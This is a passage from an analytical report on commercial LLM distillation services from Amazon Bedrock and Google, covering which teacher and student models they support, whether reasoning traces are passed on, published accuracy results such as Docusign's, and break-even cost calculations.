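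For jobs that use logs, AWS strongly recommends at least 100 pairs of prompts and answers. For Bedrock to reuse the answers, all 100 should come from the chosen teacher. The maximum is 15,000 prompts or pairs, and Bedrock can expand a smaller set to that size with synthetic data. AWS doesn't say how often Bedrock reaches the maximum, and it doesn't promise that Bedrock will add any data. The customer pays for the teacher's extra answers.

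In a job like that, nobody at the company would have read most of the training data. Since May 2025, Amazon has given customers a sample of up to 50 synthetic prompts, or 25 for Anthropic models. It also reports which of the customer's prompts Bedrock rejected and why. Fifty prompts out of 15,000 is one in 300. If the sample is random, a fault that affects 1 per cent of the prompts has about a 40 per cent chance of appearing in it. A fault that affects 10 per cent would almost certainly appear.

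The extra data seems to help. When AWS tested it on function calls, it improved the student further, though by much less than plain distillation had.

Bedrock therefore takes over more of the work than OpenAI's service did, which matters for the third test, whether the developer keeps control. But the customer still decides what to build, and Amazon describes no step in the pipeline where its staff review the task or the finished student. Bedrock automatically rejects some prompts, but that is a weak form of oversight. This arrangement is closer to Drexler's original picture than to in-house production of specialists.

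### From preview to general availability

The December 2024 preview ran in two US regions and offered models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta. Amazon made the service generally available on 1 May 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025) lists three new teachers: Amazon's Nova Premier, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The new students were Nova Pro and two very small Llama models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Amazon had released Nova Premier the day before, and AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) promoted it as a teacher.

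Amazon also introduced synthetic data for function calls, the sample of synthetic prompts, and more detailed progress reports. During the preview, customers could not see how far a job had got. Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation が一般提供開始となりました*, a hands-on account from a Japanese cloud consultancy, describes the progress reports as welcome because jobs took a long time and often failed.

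In July 2025 Amazon began letting customers pay for some custom models by the token instead of renting capacity by the hour. On 16 October it began letting them further customize models they had already fine-tuned or distilled, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. The weather company could, for example, fine-tune its student model on the questions it got wrong, without repeating the original training.

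The company could also use the second round to teach the student an unrelated task. Amazon's description doesn't limit a student to one task, so a customer could add skills over successive rounds, though the model might not keep the earlier ones. The October change makes it harder to assume that each Bedrock job produces one model for one purpose.

### Teachers and students from the same provider

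Bedrock requires the teacher and student models to come from the same provider, so a large Llama model can teach a small Llama model but not a small Nova model. AWS stated this rule when it previewed the feature but didn't explain it.

A customer who wants to distill a provider's best model on Bedrock must use one of that provider's smaller models as the student. The method doesn't require this rule, because Bedrock trains the student on text, which any language model can learn from. The rule does have a commercial effect, since customers could never use the service to train an open-weight Llama model on Claude's answers.

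AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* listed the following pairs on 26 September 2026. The last column is inferred from the retirement dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, as of 4 November, and from AWS's page on Nova Premier.

| Teacher | Permitted students | Can customers still start a job? |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | Nova Lite, Nova Micro | Apparently yes |
| Nova Premier | Nova Pro, Nova Lite, Nova Micro | Probably not: the teacher was due to retire on 14 September |
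| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B, 3.2 1B, 3.3 70B | No: the teacher retired on 7 July |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 1B, 3.2 3B | No: no student is open to training |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 1B, 3.2 3B | No: no student is open to training |

Amazon retired the 1B and 3B students on the same day as Llama 3.1 405B. It then moved the other Llama models in the table to "Legacy" status on 30 September. Existing customers can still use a Legacy model, but nobody can start a new fine-tuning job on it. Companies that had trained students from these models have until 30 March 2027 to move to something else.

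AWS's list of pairs still included Llama 3.1 405B more than eleven weeks after requests to that model had stopped working. A customer who used the list to plan a project could have chosen a teacher that was no longer available.

Nova Premier's end-of-life date is uncertain. AWS's *Nova Premier* gives 14 September 2026, but also lists 31 October as the earliest possible date. The November lifecycle page doesn't mention the model. September is more likely, because eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reported in July that AWS had set a September end date. It also repeated a Business Insider report that Amazon was scaling back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier model.

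That leaves Nova Pro as the only teacher, with Nova Lite and Nova Micro as its students. Amazon does not list any of the three as retired or scheduled for retirement.

### How old the remaining teacher is

Amazon announced Nova Pro and the distillation service at the same event in December 2024. The journalist 三木 (2025) reported in *AWSが“民主化”する生成AIトレンド「蒸留」とは* that Amazon intended Nova Pro from the start as a teacher for Lite and Micro.

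Two years later, Bedrock sells far newer models. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. None of these four is on the list of teachers. Amazon has even begun to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it added to Bedrock nine months after announcing Nova Pro.

The age of Bedrock's models matters because a student is normally trained to match its teacher. OpenAI customers could use a GPT-5 model as the teacher for an older student, but on Bedrock both the teacher and the student are old. A recent small model may do a customer's task as well as Nova Pro without any further training.

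Amazon now offers other ways to save money. In December 2026 it released Ergo, a fast open-weight model for programming. Customers can fine-tune it on SageMaker AI, a separate Amazon service, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). In Amazon's own programming test, Ergo solved 65.4 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 per cent. But Opus took about 3.5 times as long and cost about ten times as much per task, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026).

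Amazon is also testing a system that sends each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. AWS says early tests saved 40 to 50 per cent, though only a closed group of customers can use the system so far. For many companies, choosing among general models this way would be much simpler than distillation, because they wouldn't have to collect training data or maintain a specialist student model for each task.

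### Claude is unavailable for distillation

The September list includes no Claude models. A notice above it says that distillation of Anthropic models is currently unavailable on Bedrock, with "no confirmed timeline" for its return.

The notice is on the documentation site for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, but it probably describes the whole service, because every pair listed beneath it is in a US region. An independent report supports this. The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs* had reported by the end of June 2026 that Bedrock's distillation service supported only Nova and Llama models.

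Amazon's main site is less consistent. As of June 2026, its overview of distillation doesn't name the supported providers, and the change log up to late August doesn't record a withdrawal. The product page, *Model distillation*, still names Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 as a teacher. But its list of models matches the May 2025 announcement and includes teachers and students that Amazon has since retired, so it is weak evidence that the Claude option still exists. Amazon must have withdrawn the option between May 2025 and June 2026. The notice gives no reason, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic appears to have given one elsewhere.

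Restoring Claude distillation on Bedrock would require at least one new model. When the service became generally available, it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 as the teacher and Claude 3 Haiku as the student, and ran Claude distillation jobs in Oregon. Amazon retired Claude 3 Haiku there on 10 September 2026.

Amazon may be able to make specialized models from Claude for its own use, which its customers can't do through Bedrock. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that some Amazon engineers were distilling Anthropic models into smaller ones for internal use because they expected costs to rise when Amazon started paying for Claude by the token. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that Amazon had certain rights to do this. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the new arrangement would raise costs. Bedrock customers can still buy answers from the newest Claude models, just as OpenAI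 still sells access to its general-purpose teacher models.

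## What does Google pass from teacher to student?

Google's distillation service for Gemini, which opened to approved customers in May 2026, trains the student on the teacher's reasoning traces as well as its final answers. The customer uploads prompts and gets back a trained model, apparently without seeing the teacher's output. OpenAI also let customers use a reasoning model as a teacher, but their student models almost certainly trained only on its final answers.

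### The earlier interface

Google's first documented distillation interface was part of Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building and running AI models. (Google renamed the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026.) A programmer specified a teacher, a student, a file of training data and a storage folder for the results. In Google Cloud's example, Gemini 1.0 Pro was the teacher and Gemma 2B was the student, so the interface could distill a model with secret weights into one that anyone may download. Neither of Google's two current services offers this, because in one both models are Gemini models and in the other both have open weights.

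The teacher could also be a model the customer had already tuned. For example, the retailer could have trained Gemini on a few hundred replies by its best staff, then used that tuned model to teach a small Gemma. The 2026 service lists only the standard Gemini 3.1 Pro as a teacher.

Google seems to have developed the new service from the old interface. A later Google Cloud reference page keeps the Gemma example but replaces the named Gemini teacher with a link to a list of supported models. Google's *Class DistillationSpec*, which documents the same object in a newer programming library, includes a "prompt dataset" field that requests to the 2026 service use.

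Ordinary supervised tuning of Gemini is a separate product that needs no teacher, because the customer supplies the answers. Google has been expanding it while OpenAI closes its equivalent. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google also offers a preview of reinforcement learning for Gemini, in which a program or another model scores the outputs. A larger model could therefore help train a smaller one by scoring its answers, without writing any for it to copy.

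### Prompts in, several answers out

For the Gemini Distillation Service, the customer prepares a file of up to 50,000 prompts, and Google Cloud recommends at least 1,000. A prompt can include general instructions and earlier turns of a conversation, as long as it ends with a user message. In one of Google's sample records, the user asks for a summary of a text about choosing coloured thread, the model gives one, and the record ends with the user pasting in instructions for an egg-and-spoon race. The teacher must infer that the user wants another summary, and the student learns from the teacher's response. The retailer could upload its longer support conversations in the same form.

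Gemini 3.1 Pro then answers each prompt one to five times, depending on the `candidateCount` setting, which defaults to four. Repeated answers recover some of the information that a single written answer loses. In the earlier support reply example, the teacher gave "refund" a probability of 0.70, so a single sampled reply would contain an alternative 30 per cent of the time, while four replies would include at least one alternative 76 per cent of the time. On harder questions, the answers may also include several routes to the same conclusion.

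The extra answers don't make the training data more accurate. If the teacher gets 80 per cent of its answers right, a fifth of the training examples will be wrong whether it answers each prompt once or four times. With four answers per prompt and independent mistakes, 59 per cent of prompts would have at least one wrong answer. Google warns that the student's quality depends on the teacher's output, but it documents no step that removes wrong answers. Customers can't remove them either, because training starts automatically once the teacher has finished.

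### Training on the reasoning

Google Cloud says the student learns from the teacher's final responses and its "raw thoughts", meaning its reasoning traces. The traces might help by showing how the teacher reached an answer. For example, suppose a shopper buys three £12 mugs in a three-for-two offer, pays £24, and wants to return one. The retailer's rule is to recalculate the price of what the shopper keeps. Two mugs cost £24 without the offer, so the shopper gets no refund.

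A student trained only on the final reply learns that this shopper gets no refund. It may give the same answer to the next shopper who returns a mug, even one who paid full price. The trace contains the calculation, so a student that learns to reproduce it is more likely to get the next case right.

Google has not published the loss it uses. If it trains on text alone, the simplest version is

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}) \;-\; \sum_{j} \log p(a_j \mid x, r, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

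where *x* is the prompt, *r* is the teacher's trace and *a* is its answer. The first sum falls as the student gets better at reproducing the trace. The second falls as it gets better at producing the answer once the trace is in front of it. Without the trace, only the second sum remains, and the student has to go straight from the ticket to "no refund".

A student that has learned to reason like its teacher will probably also write long traces in use, which take time and computation. The retailer would gain little from them on routine questions, such as those about opening hours.

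### Does the student also learn from probabilities?

The text describing the documentation's diagram of the process adds a third item to what the student learns from, listing "responses, reasoning patterns, and distributions". "Distributions" often means the teacher's next-word probabilities, as it does in *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

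Google runs both models, so it could train on those probabilities, and it has apparently done so for its own products. *Gemini 2.5*, a set of study notes that seems to reproduce Google's account, describes the smaller Gemini 2.5 models as distilled from a shortened list of the teacher's probabilities. One of those models is Gemini 2.5 Flash, the student in the service Google sells to customers.

But this is weak evidence about the customer service. The word appears once, in a diagram's description, while the main text mentions only responses and raw thoughts. The word could also refer to the spread of the teacher's four answers to each prompt. Training on probabilities normally requires both models to use the same vocabulary, which Google doesn't confirm for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The documentation supports training on answers and traces, but doesn't establish whether the service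 also trains on probabilities.

If Google's service passes on probabilities, the student could be less narrow than the customer's prompts suggest. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognize handwritten 3s even though its training examples included none.

### Passes, checkpoints and second rounds

Customers can set the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, from 1 to 100, with a default of 4. They can also scale the size of each adjustment to the student from a quarter of the normal amount to four times it. Amazon's documented settings for Bedrock include neither choice.

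Under the defaults, the student trains on each prompt 16 times, as four answers repeated four times. Google's sample request sets 20 epochs and five answers, which makes 100 times. With that much repetition a student may start to memorize the examples and do worse on new ones. The service therefore saves ten intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the student at different stages of training, and gives the customer a way to send prompts to them. The customer can then pick whichever does best on prompts kept out of the training file. Google recommends comparing the result with both the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash and the teacher. (A known fault made the console show every checkpoint as coming from epoch 0.)

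Customers can also resume training from a checkpoint. If the retailer's student handled deliveries well but refunds badly, the retailer could upload more refund questions and continue from there. Google accepts only checkpoints that its distillation service produced, and only with the same base student. A customer that had tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on human-written replies would have to start again from the base model. Every customer would presumably have to start again if Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with a newer student.

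### How much the teacher writes

Google cuts off each of the teacher's outputs at 24,000 tokens. At the default of four answers, the largest permitted job therefore produces at most

$$50{,}000 \times 4 \times 24{,}000 = 4.8 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Setting five answers raises the limit to 6 billion. Few jobs would come anywhere near this. Suppose the retailer uploads 5,000 tickets, and for each reply the teacher writes a trace of 1,200 tokens and an answer of 300:

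| | Largest job at default settings | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Tokens per answer, including the trace | 24,000 | 1,500 |
| Tokens the teacher writes | 4.8 billion | 30 million |
| Tokens the student trains on in four epochs | 19.2 billion | 120 million |

The retailer's job is 160 times smaller than the largest job. Of the teacher's 30 million tokens, 24 million are reasoning tokens. On these assumptions, four-fifths of what Google passes to the student is reasoning that the retailer would not get by asking the teacher the same questions.

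The distillation service's caps are well below the teacher's limits elsewhere. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* lists the teacher's limits as about a million input tokens and 65,536 output tokens. The distillation service allows 8,000 input tokens per prompt and stops the job if more than a tenth of the prompts are longer. It also limits the prompt file to 1 GB. A file of 50,000 prompts can therefore hold an average of 20,000 bytes per prompt, or roughly 5,000 tokens of English, so a very large job would reach the file limit before the token limit.

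The output cap is more likely to do damage. Google acknowledges that cutting off long outputs may affect the student. The cap seems to cover both the reasoning trace and the answer. If so, an output that is too long loses its answer first, because the answer comes after the trace. The student would then train on thousands of tokens of reasoning that never reach an answer. This would happen most often on the hardest problems, where a reasoning teacher is most useful.

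### Can the customer see the traces?

Google probably doesn't give customers the text the teacher produces. Its documentation lists only three outputs from a job: the finished student, the checkpoints, and the endpoints, which are the addresses where software can send prompts to the student and checkpoints. During a job, the console charts the training loss and the number of training tokens, but it doesn't show the teacher's progress.

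The way the service handles repeat jobs suggests the same thing. A single call both samples from the teacher and trains the student, so a customer who wants to train on the same prompts again must run the teacher on them again. If the retailer tried three different settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would write 90 million tokens instead of 30 million. A customer who had the first set of answers could reuse it.

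The customer can still send the same prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro through the ordinary API, but the answers will not be the exact ones that the student was trained on. That makes mistakes hard to trace. If the student's answers start to include promises of refunds that the retailer doesn't owe, the retailer can't look up whether the teacher's answers included them too. Amazon at least shows customers a sample of the prompts that Bedrock generates.

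If the student has learned to imitate the teacher's traces, its own traces might resemble them and so reveal something about them. Google Cloud's documentation doesn't cover whether customers can read the student's traces. Providers' contracts often forbid customers to extract hidden reasoning. On the first of the three tests, Google's position resembles OpenAI's, although in Google's case the withheld traces influence a model that the customer uses.

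### Who can use the Gemini service

Google introduced the service on 8 May 2026 in what it calls early access. A customer must ask Google to approve a specific project, and approval lasts for an initial 30 days. A newly approved project can run four jobs at once by default, all in Google's Iowa data centre region. Google doesn't explain what happens to a finished student when the 30 days end.

Google's service handles only text, not images, video or function calls, so a customer could not use it to build the weather agent from Amazon's examples.

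Some early products come with a ban on production use, meaning use in a live product. Google's documentation for this one neither states such a ban nor rules it out, and its "Model limitations" entry is empty. Elsewhere in the documentation, Google promises "production-grade efficiency" and advises customers to choose prompts that resemble their production traffic, which suggests that it doesn't ban production use altogether. The terms that approved customers accept could still restrict it.

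Approval gives Google a chance to decide what customers build, which is the third test for in-house production of specialists. But Google justifies its access rules by performance and computing capacity, and it describes no review of the customer's task or the finished student. It offers versions of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work only for defensive uses it has approved, but its distillation rules include no similar check on purpose.

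By 23 November 2026, Google Cloud had announced no changes to the service, so it was probably still in early access. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash eleven days after opening the service, and followed it with Gemini 3.8 Flash by September and the first Gemini 4 models by October. The last known student, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was already a generation behind its teacher in May.

A customer who wants to train a small Gemini model must therefore choose between supervised tuning and distillation. Supervised tuning offers a much newer student, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the customer has to supply the answers and gets no traces. The distillation service supplies answers and traces, but for an older student, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Distillation would be the better choice only if the traces helped more than the improvement from 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and Google offers no figures that would settle this.

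### Distillation between open-weight models

Google's other service is easier to get into, because every project can run at least one tuning job without special approval. As of November 2026, Google Cloud listed one teacher, GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and eight students: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and four of Google's own Gemma 3. Google had documented the service by June but added GLM 5.2 to its platform only in late August, so the service presumably had a different teacher at first.

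| | Gemini Distillation Service | Distillation for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.2 |
| Students | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) |
| Length limit per example | 8,000 tokens in, 24,000 out | 8,192 tokens |
| Teacher's answers | Not among the documented outputs | Saved to the customer's storage |
| Student's weights | Not among the documented outputs | Saved to the customer's storage |
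| Access | Approved projects | Any project with tuning quota |

Google's service lets a Z.ai model teach an Alibaba or Google model, whereas Amazon requires teacher and student to come from the same provider. Models from different companies usually have different vocabularies, so Google's service is unlikely to train the student on the teacher's probabilities. It also saves the teacher's answers as a labeled dataset, as one would expect if the student learns from text.

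This file solves several problems with the Gemini service. The retailer could read the answers, remove the bad ones, and train again through supervised tuning without paying for the teacher to generate them again. It could also use the cleaned file to tune a newer model, since Google supports supervised tuning for 24 open models, including the more recent Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. The retailer can also export the student's weights and run them on other hardware.

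Google advises customers to use this kind of distillation when the teacher is much better than the student at the task, particularly for tasks that take several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics and some questions in science or medicine. It expects smaller gains where the student is already nearly as good, or where the task is to look up a short fact and a reasoning trace adds nothing. This advice suggests that the student trains on GLM's traces as well as its answers, though Google doesn't say so directly.

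The advice is believable, partly because some customers are told not to bother, but Google gives no measurements to support it. If the prompt, trace and answer all have to fit into 8,192 tokens, the advice may also be hard to follow for long mathematical solutions, where Google expects traces to help most. The retailer's tickets would fit easily. By Google's reasoning, traces should help little with questions such as "Where is my order?" and more with the three-for-two refund.

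## How good are the students, and when do they pay for themselves?

Students usually score close to their teachers on the task they trained for, in results that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Docusign have published. But these figures all come from companies that sell a distillation service or built a product with one, and none of the tests includes a newer small model, which may be the customer's best alternative. Whether a student also saves money depends mostly on volume. Docusign saves a great deal because it processes more than a million documents a day, while the retailer with a few thousand tickets a week might need years to recover its costs.

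### The published scores

To judge a student, a customer needs four scores on the same test. The untrained student's score shows whether distillation helped, and the teacher's score shows how much quality the customer gives up by switching. A newer small model with a good prompt shows whether there was any need to train a student at all. The fourth score is the distilled student's own. The providers have published at most three of these:

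| Task | Teacher and student | Untrained student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by tone (Microsoft) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 76.2% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Naming the grape in a wine (OpenAI) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 79.3% | 79.7% |
| Calling the only function on offer (Amazon) | Llama 405B, Llama 3B | 47.8% | 82.6% | In a chart only |
| Choosing and calling one of several functions (Amazon) | Llama 405B, Llama 3B | 58.6% | 82.8% | In a chart only |

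In both tests with GPT-4o, distillation closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher. Google's documentation gives no comparable scores for either of its services.

The wine test has a few small weaknesses. OpenAI trained only one student, and it drew the 300 test reviews from the whole French collection without removing the 500 used for training, so a few may have appeared in both. French wine may also have been a favourable choice. A developer who reused the task to compare prompted models, without distillation, found French wines easier to identify than Italian ones, in a project listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

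The student was the slowest model in the tutorial's own run, although the tutorial promises a faster one. GPT-4o answered the 300 prompts in 20 seconds, the untrained GPT-4o mini in 27, and the student in 37. This was a single run over the internet, with many requests in parallel and answers of only a few words, so the times may reflect the load on OpenAI's servers more than how fast each model writes. Still, a customer who needs speed should measure it on the finished student.

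### Amazon's headline claims

When Amazon made its service generally available, AWS said that distilled models were up to 500 per cent faster and 75 per cent cheaper than the originals. It said they lost less than 2 per cent of accuracy in uses such as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that software has looked up. AWS did not name the models, the test or the baseline. Both the speed and price figures are best cases, since AWS's product page also puts "up to" before the price figure.

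Taken literally, "500 per cent faster" means six times as fast, since five times as fast would be 400 per cent faster. If the teacher takes 6 seconds to reply, a student six times as fast takes 1 second and one five times as fast takes 1.2 seconds. What AWS timed matters more than this difference, because a model can start its answer quickly but finish it slowly, or the reverse.

The only detailed speed figures AWS gives are much lower. They come from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, and compare Llama models before distillation. Llama 3B had 72 per cent less delay than Llama 405B (3.6 times as quick) and generated text 140 per cent faster (2.4 times as quick). Distillation doesn't change a model's speed, so these figures should roughly hold for a distilled Llama 3B. The teacher here has 135 times as many parameters as the student, so other pairs on Bedrock may well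 show smaller gains.

The importance of a 2 per cent loss of accuracy depends on how often the teacher is wrong. If the teacher gets 95 of 100 answers right and the student gets 93, the customer has to deal with seven mistakes instead of five, an increase of 40 per cent.

### Function calls

Amazon's most informative test is on function calling, which is also the weather agent's job. AWS used only the entertainment examples from BFCL v2, a public collection of function-calling tasks. It trained on about 200 of them and tested on about 200 others.

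The test had two parts. In the "simple" part, the model got one function and had to call it correctly. In the "multiple" part, it usually got two to four and had to pick the right one. For example, the request "Get weather of Ha Noi for me" came with one function that books an Uber and another that looks up the weather. A program then checked whether the function's name and the types and values of the inputs were correct.

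Plain distillation, in which the student trains only on the teacher's answers to the original prompts, raised the simple score from 47.8 to 78.3 per cent and the multiple score from 58.6 to 74.2. Adding Bedrock's synthetic data raised them to 82.6 and 82.8.

The benefit of the synthetic data is less certain than that of distillation. The three scores on the simple part match 11, 18 and 19 right answers out of 23. There could have been 46 or 69 questions, but if there were 23, the student got only one more right with the synthetic data. The multiple part presumably had more questions, so its larger improvement is better evidence. AWS reports an average relative gain of 5.8 per cent from the synthetic data, but its scores give gains of 5.5 per cent on the simple part and 11.6 per cent on the multiple part, which average 8.5.

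These scores might be too low for an agent. If a task requires five calls in a row and the student gets each one right 83 per cent of the time, it will complete the task without a mistake only about 39 per cent of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. AWS describes the student's accuracy as comparable to the teacher's, but the text does not give the teacher's score, so it is hard to tell how much of this weakness comes from using a smaller model.

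AWS also reports in *Amazon Nova Premier* that Nova Pro was 20 per cent more accurate at calling functions after distillation from Nova Premier, and that it "consistently matched" its teacher. AWS doesn't name the test or say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If Nova Pro scored 60 per cent before distillation, it could have scored either 72 or 80 per cent afterwards.

The other result comes from Amazon's video search tutorial. The original search system used a Claude Haiku model to work out what the user was looking for. According to the copy of the tutorial on HKU SPACE's website, a search took 2 to 4 seconds, and the Haiku step accounted for 75 per cent of that. The AI Report's *AWS Demonstrates Model Distillation Technique to Optimize Video Semantic Search Latency*, a short summary of the tutorial, reports that distillation cut cost by 95 per cent and delay by 50 per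 cent.

Most of that cost saving probably came from switching models. Amazon charges the same for a custom Nova model as for the standard one, so an untrained Nova model with the same prompts would have cost the same. Distillation can be credited only with whatever accuracy it added, and the summary reports that accuracy held up but gives no score.

### Docusign

Docusign, which sells software for signing and managing contracts, provides the fullest account from a customer. It extracts more than 50 kinds of information from contracts, such as the date each one takes effect. Docusign's *How a Small Model Learned to Do a Large Model's Job* explains that even this date can be ambiguous. A lease might take effect when the parties sign it or when the tenancy begins, so Docusign's legal experts first had to write guidelines.

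Docusign put those guidelines into long prompts for a large reasoning model, with a separate prompt for each kind of information. The model labeled a collection of anonymized contracts, and Docusign trained a smaller model on the labels. This is distillation, although *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, Microsoft's account of the project by an employee posting as AliciaFrame (2025), mentions only fine-tuning.

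Docusign trained OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building with AI, but it seems to have built its own system for producing and checking the labels. The case is therefore better evidence for distillation by an expert team on a hosted platform than for ready-made distillation services.

Docusign measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision, *P*, and recall, *R*:

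$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of the items in the contracts that the model finds. A model with 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall has an F1 of about 85 per cent. Docusign compares its student with two larger models:

| Student compared with | Accuracy | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its teacher | About 1 point lower | About a hundredth | A quarter of the delay |
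| The large model it replaced, which Docusign had not fine-tuned | 7 points higher | About a twentieth | Eight times the throughput, half the processing time |

In the second row, the student's improvement over the larger model it replaced probably came from the teacher's reasoning ability and from the work that lawyers and engineers put into the teacher's prompts. If both rows use the same test, the teacher was about 8 points better than the old model, and the teacher apparently had no fine-tuning either. Distillation made that quality affordable, since the teacher would have cost about five times as much as the old model.

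Some of the saving comes from making fewer calls. The teacher needed dozens of specialized passes over a contract, whereas the student extracts several kinds of information at once with a shorter prompt. If the teacher makes 20 calls per contract and the student makes two, each student call needs to cost only a tenth as much for the total to fall to a hundredth. An OpenAI customer who trained on saved pairs unchanged would have missed this saving, because each pair contained the original long prompt.

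Other accounts of the project give very different figures. Microsoft reported that the cost per document fell by more than 50 per cent and that processing became twice as fast. Docusign's chief executive, Allan Thygesen, claimed a more than fiftyfold improvement in AI processing costs over prompting large models directly, according to Constellation Research's *Docusign says Intelligent Agreement Platform hits inflection point*. Across all the accounts, the student's cost ranges from a half to a hundredth of the cost it is compared with. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they may cover different versions of the system, and the cost per document may include work that doesn't involve the model.

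Docusign seems to have built its test set carefully. Each item had three independent annotations, and a panel settled disagreements. But Docusign does not give the test set's size, the models' names, the project's cost or the untrained student's score. Without that score, it is impossible to tell how much training improved the student.

Microsoft's post describes two other customers, but neither mentions a teacher model, so their results are weaker evidence and apply to fine-tuning in general. Decagon, which builds customer service agents, reports that its small fine-tuned models outperformed larger ones. Discovery Bank cut its response time from 5–6 seconds to 1.5–2 seconds, largely by merging three steps into one.

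### The break-even point

A student costs money to make and then saves a little on each request. It pays for itself after *N* requests, where

$$N = \frac{F}{c_T - c_S}$$

*F* is the set-up cost, *c_T* is the teacher's cost per request, and *c_S* is the student's. Suppose set-up costs $2,000, the teacher costs 1 cent per request and the student costs a quarter of a cent, which is the 75 per cent saving in Amazon's claim. Each request then saves three-quarters of a cent, and

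$$N = \frac{2{,}000}{0.01 - 0.0025} \approx 267{,}000$$

If the retailer receives 5,000 tickets a week, it saves $37.50 a week and breaks even after 53 weeks.

Little of the $2,000 would go on training. Metal Toad, a consultancy, puts the price of fine-tuning Nova Pro at $0.008 per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, one pass over 5,000 training tickets, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token reply, would cost $52, and four passes would cost $208. Microsoft offers half-price training on spare capacity, which would save the retailer about $100 on a $208 job. Most of *F* goes to paying people to write the prompt, check the teacher's answers and build a test. OpenAI warned customers that they might have to refine the data and train again, and each attempt adds to the total.

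Docusign must have spent far more, but its volume makes even a very high set-up cost reasonable. If its teacher cost 1 cent per document, then at Docusign's ratios the student would cost 0.01 cents and the old model 0.2 cents. On a million documents a day, the student would save $9,900 a day compared with the teacher, so a $1 million project would pay for itself in 101 days. Compared with the old model, it would save $1,900 a day and take about 526 days. The dollar amounts are invented, but payback takes about five times as long when the baseline is the old model, whatever the teacher costs.

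### Renting capacity by the hour

The formula holds only if the customer pays per request. On Bedrock, customers originally had to run a custom model on provisioned throughput, which means renting capacity by the hour whether or not they use it. The rent can easily exceed the savings from using the student.

Amazon removed this requirement for Nova models that customers fine-tuned or distilled on or after 16 July 2025, according to AWS's *Announcing on-demand deployment for custom Amazon Nova models in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). AWS's general guide, *Increase model invocation capacity with Provisioned Throughput in Amazon Bedrock*, still says customers must rent capacity to use a custom model, at the same hourly price as its base model.

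Amazon asks customers to contact its sales staff for most of these prices. However, its price list, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, still shows one for the old Llama 2 models of $21.18 an hour with a one-month commitment. That comes to $15,757.92 for a 31-day month. If *r* is the hourly rent and *t* is the number of hours, the break-even point becomes

$$N = \frac{F + rt}{c_T}$$

There is no *c_S* because the rent covers the student's requests. With the same $2,000 set-up cost and a teacher that costs 1 cent per request, the customer needs about 1.78 million requests in the first month to break even. Each later month needs about 1.58 million to cover the rent, or one request every 1.7 seconds, day and night. These figures assume that one rented unit can handle that many requests.

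The retailer handles about 22,000 tickets a month, which would cost about $221 with the teacher. Using the student instead would cost $15,758 in rent.

Bedrock has a cheaper way to run open-weight students, which might suit a Qwen model exported from Google's distillation service. Customers upload the model and pay by the minute while it is active. Amazon says that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needs two units, which together cost about 11.4 cents a minute at US prices, or $5,105 for a month of continuous use. Bedrock shuts the model down after five minutes without a request, but the retailer's model would rarely shut down because a ticket arrives every two minutes on average. If the retailer instead answered its tickets in hourly batches, and each batch took less than five minutes, it would pay about $425 a month, which is still nearly twice what the teacher costs.

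### The sum at current prices

Customers of Amazon's service can avoid the rent by choosing a Nova student. CostBench's *All Amazon Bedrock Plans & Pricing*, a price comparison last checked in August 2026, lists Nova Micro at $0.035 per million input tokens and $0.14 per million output tokens. A distilled Nova Micro costs the same, so answering 1,000 tickets would cost about 8 cents if each used 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

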